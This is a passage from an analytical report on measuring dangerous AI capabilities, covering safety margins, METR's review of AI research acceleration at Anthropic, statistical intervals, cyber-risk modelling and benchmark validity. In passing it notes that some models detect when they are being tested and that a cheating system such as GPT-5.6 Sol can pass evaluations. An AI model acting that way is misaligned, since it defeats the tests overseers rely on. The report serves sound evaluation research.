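An invented example shows how large a margin might have to be. Suppose that a developer wants strong safeguards in place before any of its models has a time horizon of 40 hours, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If the next assessment is six months away, horizons could grow about 3.2-fold in the meantime. If the upper end of the interval for the current model is 2.3 times the estimate, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's expanded suite, the developer should act when the estimate reaches

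40 / (3.2 × 2.3) ≈ 5.5 hours

Testing every three months instead would raise this figure to about 10 hours. More frequent tests therefore let a developer wait longer before adding costly safeguards. Neither figure accounts for under-elicitation, which is the hardest part to estimate. An ordinary margin would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a new scaffold.

The example also assumes that progress continues at its usual pace. If progress speeds up, a margin based on the old trend becomes too small, and the developer may not notice until the next assessment. Anthropic's policy treats acceleration as a danger in itself.

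### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough public attempt so far to judge whether a developer is near a threshold for automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, and METR took no payment from Anthropic.

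The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

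METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimate changes with the analysis:

| Estimate of the speedup | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment, from all the evidence | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
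| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 | – |

The 95% interval reflects noise in the index under one method, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the method. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgment after weighing all the evidence, including some it could not publish.

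METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From released models alone, someone could still have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

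METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 (2^0.8) times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its forecasts. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

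### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling, which was also METR's central estimate. Taken alone, the index result of 1.9 implies a slightly less than even chance that the true figure is above 2. More index data of the same kind would narrow the interval, but researchers would still have to decide which models to include and which period to compare them with.

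Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy partly supports her, because it requires only that AI's contribution to doubling the rate of progress be plausibly substantial, not that AI alone caused the doubling. A 1.7-fold speedup from AI would therefore not by itself keep Anthropic below the threshold. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, and METR acknowledges that its comparison period might have been unusually slow. If it was, the speedup over the fastest earlier rate would be less than twofold.

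Anthropic described the research speedup from AI differently in the public and private versions of its risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version in August stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

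A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was confident of being below the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because a company can cross a warning threshold before the danger is high. Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

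The policy requires a full external review if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and if its risk report leaves out too much for an outside safety researcher to meaningfully assess it. The reviewer gets a nearly complete version of the report and publishes an opinion on its reasoning and redactions. Below the threshold, the policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

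### What outside readers can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

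Readers can therefore examine the index and argue about the difference between 1.9 and 1.4, but they have to take much of the rest on trust. This matters most for METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the current acceleration. The threshold depends partly on what caused the acceleration, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI were redacted. Publishing the redacted material might not end the disagreement. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine them.

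METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

Even a report without redactions can be impossible for the public to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the staff survey.

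Ordinary test results are also often hard to check. Most of the published scores that McFadyen and colleagues examined were reported without the token limit or the number of attempts. OpenAI's August announcement that Astra might be Critical gave no scores, so outsiders could not judge how borderline the case was. That omission is understandable for a warning issued within a day. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to include evaluation results and the other evidence it considered, but its list of required contents does not mention confidence intervals, the number of attempts or elicitation methods.

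### The gap between results and risk

Even with full reporting, evaluators would still have to infer real-world behavior from test results. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

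METR's assessment has this gap too. METR estimates a doubling on well-specified tasks but is uncertain how far that speedup extends to broader work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the index that suggests rapid progress is becoming less able to measure it.

For misuse, the gap between test results and real-world risk depends partly on people. A model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may or may not help a novice, who also has to obtain materials, carry out laboratory work and notice mistakes. A trial in which people attempt part of the work with and without the model resembles the real threat more closely than a set of questions does, but it needs many participants, and researchers can't ethically let anyone complete the dangerous steps. Neither method measures how many people would attempt misuse or whether safeguards would stop them. Developers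 usually rely on expert judgment for these factors, although some researchers have begun to estimate them with quantitative risk models.

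## How far would better-described distributions improve those judgments?

A fuller description of a model's performance helps most when an evaluator has seen too few results, and much less when the test may not have brought out the model's full ability or when the test tasks differ from the real danger.

### Six successes in twenty

Suppose that a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50% success rate on some class of hacking tasks, and its model solves 6 of 20, or 30%. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

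[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 15% to 52%, so the developer can't exclude that the model is over the threshold. If the model instead solves 24 of 80 tasks, the interval is 21% to 41%, and sampling error alone can no longer plausibly explain a result so far below 50%.

The 60 extra tasks have to be new. Four attempts at each of the original 20 tasks would also give 80 results, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. With an intraclass correlation of 0.78, as in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 described earlier, those 80 results would give about as much information as 24 separate tasks. The interval would be 16% to 50%, which just reaches the threshold.

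Now suppose that a better scaffold would have raised the model's success rate by 20 points. The typical error of the test combines this bias, b, with the sampling error:

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

| Tasks | 95% interval | Interval moved up by 20 points | Typical error with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 35% to 72% | 22.5 points |
| 80 | 21% to 41% | 41% to 61% | 20.6 points |
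| 2,000 | 28% to 32% | 48% to 52% | 20.0 points |

Using a hundred times as many tasks would remove almost all the sampling error but reduce the typical error by only about a tenth. The threshold is within the corrected interval in every row.

More data does help the developer in one way. With 80 tasks, the top of the original interval is 9 points below the threshold, and with 2,000 it is 18 points below, so the conclusion holds even if the evaluation understates the model's score by up to 18 points. The developer then needs evidence about elicitation to argue that nobody could get 18 more points out of the model, but a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points.

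### From a success rate to expected harm

Even a perfectly measured success rate is not an estimate of risk, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to include these factors. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure, using the formula

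expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of security tasks. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The team also had language models act as experts to produce estimates for all nine kinds of attack.

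A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. It drew a value for each factor from one expert's distribution, multiplied the values to get yearly damage, and repeated this many times for every expert. The result was a distribution of yearly damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. It was higher still for a system that could reliably solve every benchmark task. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, probably because nobody had yet seen attackers use such a capable system. The estimates are therefore least certain for highly capable systems, which are the ones developers will most need to judge.

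The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This limits what a better capability test can do for the final estimate. Suppose that the three quantities are each known to within a factor of 3 either way, the chance of success is known to within a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. The damage is then uncertain by a factor of

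e^√(3(ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 7.6

either way. A perfect test that removed all doubt about the chance of success would reduce this only to 6.7. In the models by Murray and colleagues, benchmark scores affect the other three factors as well, but only through the experts' opinions of what a score means.

The spread also raises the expected damage. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 7.6-fold uncertainty either way makes the mean about 1.7 times the median, because a few very bad years raise the average. A developer who used only the middle value of each factor would underestimate the expected damage by about 40%.

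A system's average result alone can't show how often it will cross a limit. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give an example from hiring. Under a common legal standard, a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. If two tools both average 85%, the more variable one in their example is over 60% more likely to produce an unfair result. If the average is 75%, more variation makes an unfair result less likely, because more results rise above the limit by luck.

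A worked example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares an estimated risk of 0.18 with a limit of 0.25. The comparison is easy to audit, but whether the margin of 0.07 is enough depends on the error in the estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true risk exceeds the limit is about 1% with a standard error of 0.03 and 16% with a standard error of 0.07.

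### How late might a test notice?

An evaluator may also want to know how long a dangerous capability could exist before any test found it. An early attempt at this is *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), a theoretical model that places all dangers on one scale, y. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the true level. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the true level is now y_t, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing of a threshold y* is

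1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

Suppose that the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere and that the true level rises by one unit a month. The chance that the tests have detected the crossing is 39% one month after a model crosses the threshold, 78% after three months and 95% after six. Doubling the sensitivity halves the time needed to reach each probability. If the evaluator has no tests for the first two units above the threshold, each of these times grows by two months.

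Repeated attempts at each task would make the tests more sensitive, but they can't make up for missing tests. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests close to the current level of danger, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests of much more severe dangers, which limit how late a danger can be detected.

The model gives no actual detection dates, because its authors acknowledge that test sensitivity is hard to measure. It also assumes that an AI system always fails tests above its true level, but a system that cheats can pass them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results showed. Real capabilities also don't all rise along a single scale.

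### Do benchmark horizons match real work?

Critics of better measurement can reasonably say that validity matters more than precision. METR introduced time horizons partly because, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts it, "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". Expressing ability as the time tasks take humans made the results easier to understand, but it didn't establish that a model can do other work of the same length.

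*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark time horizons usually can't be applied to real work. At an 80% success rate, it estimates that the same models' horizons are 33 times as long on benchmarks as on real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as on real work inside Google. A second comparison uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, estimated for the best models on 1 September, and gives ratios of 133 and 177. These imply horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare the same models, but in both comparisons the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR.

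The internal data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a rough check on Naam's estimates. For March, the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes and the 50% horizon about 51 minutes. For October, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam emphasises the slow growth at 80%, but the same data show rapid progress at 50%. The 80% figures are also much less certain,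 because they lie far outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported.

Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from how OpenAI counts, since a researcher may step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers give to agents rather than a gain in ability. Some real tasks may be impossible as assigned, a criticism that Naam addresses. If a fifth were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, which would still leave a gap of more than tenfold.

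Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) offers less direct evidence. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it reports that some parts of the research are becoming automated with humans still involved. This fits a short horizon on real work, but the lack of acceleration could have other causes.

Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much ordinary research an agent can do alone, although the factor of 33 is rough. One likely reason is that test designers prefer tasks a computer can mark, and those tasks also suit reinforcement learning. The gap may be smaller for attacks on networks, where success is easy to recognise. It is more likely to affect judgments about a threshold for automating AI research, because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was well chosen.

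The distribution of tasks matters even when an evaluation has better validity. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents finished 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A single time horizon can't show that difference. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with diagnostic plots that help readers judge whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November but said much more work was needed.

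### What would it cost?

Long tasks are expensive to repeat, but the model's attempts are often the cheaper part of an evaluation. AISI never paid more than $60 for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $60 each, five attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost $24,000. For comparison, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile had agent usage worth about $23,000 at list prices in a single day in October, and the median researcher had $2,400 worth.

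Measuring how long people take costs more. Paying three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of 80 week-long (40-hour) tasks would cost $960,000, and the evaluator would also have to design the tasks and mark the answers. A model's attempts at tasks this long would also use far more tokens than AISI's did. These costs are a serious objection to measuring a precise time horizon for long tasks.

This objection is weaker for tests of a particular dangerous skill, because the evaluator needs to know whether the model can do the task, not how long a person would take. The evaluator can also start with only 20 tasks. In the threshold example, if the model solved 1 of them, the 95% interval would be about 1% to 24%, and more tasks would add little. Solving 6 would justify building the other 60. The developer should fix this rule in advance, because an evaluator who keeps checking the results and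 stops when they look convenient will draw the wrong conclusion more often than a 95% interval implies.

### A new model every few months

A developer may replace a model before an evaluator has thoroughly described its performance. Traditional safety cases could assume that an approved system would stay the same until its next certified change. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using another developer's model may not control when that model changes, or even know that it has changed.

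New models can also fail in ways that no earlier distribution included. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed and would still have missed if repeated more times. It paused access, then built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

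Results from older models can still help evaluators judge new ones. If a model solves a hazardous task in 2 of 50 attempts, its successor may well solve it more often, and the evaluator knows which task to run first. A single failed attempt would not have given that warning. An evaluator who has kept task-by-task results for several models can also see how much success rates usually change between releases, and use that to set the safety margin. Evaluators therefore have a reason to put less effort into describing each model in great detail and more into repeating a good set of tests on every new one.

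### Numbers that look too certain

A simulation can turn guesses about attackers into a dollar figure, and readers may trust that figure more than the guesses justify. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their language-model estimators reported less uncertainty than the human experts, especially about highly capable AI, and also predicted less total risk. Someone who relied on those estimators alone would have got a narrower and more reassuring answer, without any evidence that it was more accurate.

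People also drop the conditions attached to numbers when they repeat them. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI had estimated that agents completed 25% of these tasks without human intervention, so the other 75% could include tasks that an agent finished with a little help.

The uncertainty would remain if the numbers were left out. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may disagree by a factor of a hundred without noticing. If they separately estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success, they can see where they differ. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their estimates.

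Evaluators can also state how little they know. Wilson and colleagues describe giving a range of probabilities, such as 25% to 50% instead of a single 40%, along with a rating of the evidence as strong, moderate or weak. For the model that solved 24 of 80 tasks, the chance of being over the threshold is close to zero if the test brought out its full ability, and about one half if the test understated that ability by 20 points. An honest report could therefore give a range from almost zero to one half and rate the evidence on elicitation as weak. Wilson and colleagues found that evaluations of hiring tools reported results without any measure of variability 75% of the time, so even much simpler statements of uncertainty would improve reporting in that field.

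### Why not rely on safeguards?

If every powerful model had strong safeguards, developers might not need precise estimates of capability. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 without determining whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual system of thresholds for a different reason. They argue that companies measure a capability and then apply a set of safeguards without measuring the risk itself, so they can't show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

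Measuring the safeguards is sometimes the better use of a testing budget. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its safeguards stop 90% or 99% of harmful attempts. The share that gets through is then either 10% or 1%, a tenfold difference. The model's success rate, with an interval of 21% to 41%, is uncertain by only about a factor of two. In this case, testing the safeguards would reduce the uncertainty about harm far more than testing another hundred tasks.

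But developers still need to know what a model can do, because this determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Filters on a public service also offer no protection if someone steals the model's parameters or if the model causes harm during internal tests. The strongest precautions, such as halting training, cost too much to apply to every model that might be dangerous.

### Which decisions would change?

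A better estimate is worth paying for if it could change what the developer does. In the simplest case, a developer should add a safeguard when

chance of crossing the threshold × harm the safeguard would then prevent > cost of the safeguard

Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. It is worth adding if the chance of that harm is above 1%, so an evaluator who puts the chance between 5% and 50% knows enough to decide. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the chance must be above 30%, and the same range is too wide to show whether the safeguard is worth adding.

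| Decision | Would a better-described distribution change it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a result somewhat below a threshold rules out a capability | Often, if good evidence on elicitation also exists |
| Which jobs to give an agent without supervision | Yes, because success varies by kind of task and between attempts |
| How much protection to build against attackers who can retry | Yes, because the average hides rare successes |
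| Whether to halt training or delay a release at great cost | Sometimes, if the result is close and sampling error is the main doubt |
| Whether to add a cheap safeguard | Rarely, because a small chance of danger is enough |
| Whether a model that has done a dangerous task can do it | No, if the evaluator has confirmed that the success was real |
| Whether a model that passes every test is below a higher threshold | No, because the evaluator needs harder tasks |

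OpenAI's decisions about Astra fall mostly into the lower half of the table. A narrower interval for the same tests would have given the company little reason to delay tightening its controls. More attempts could not have shown whether success against simulated networks carries over to well-defended real ones.
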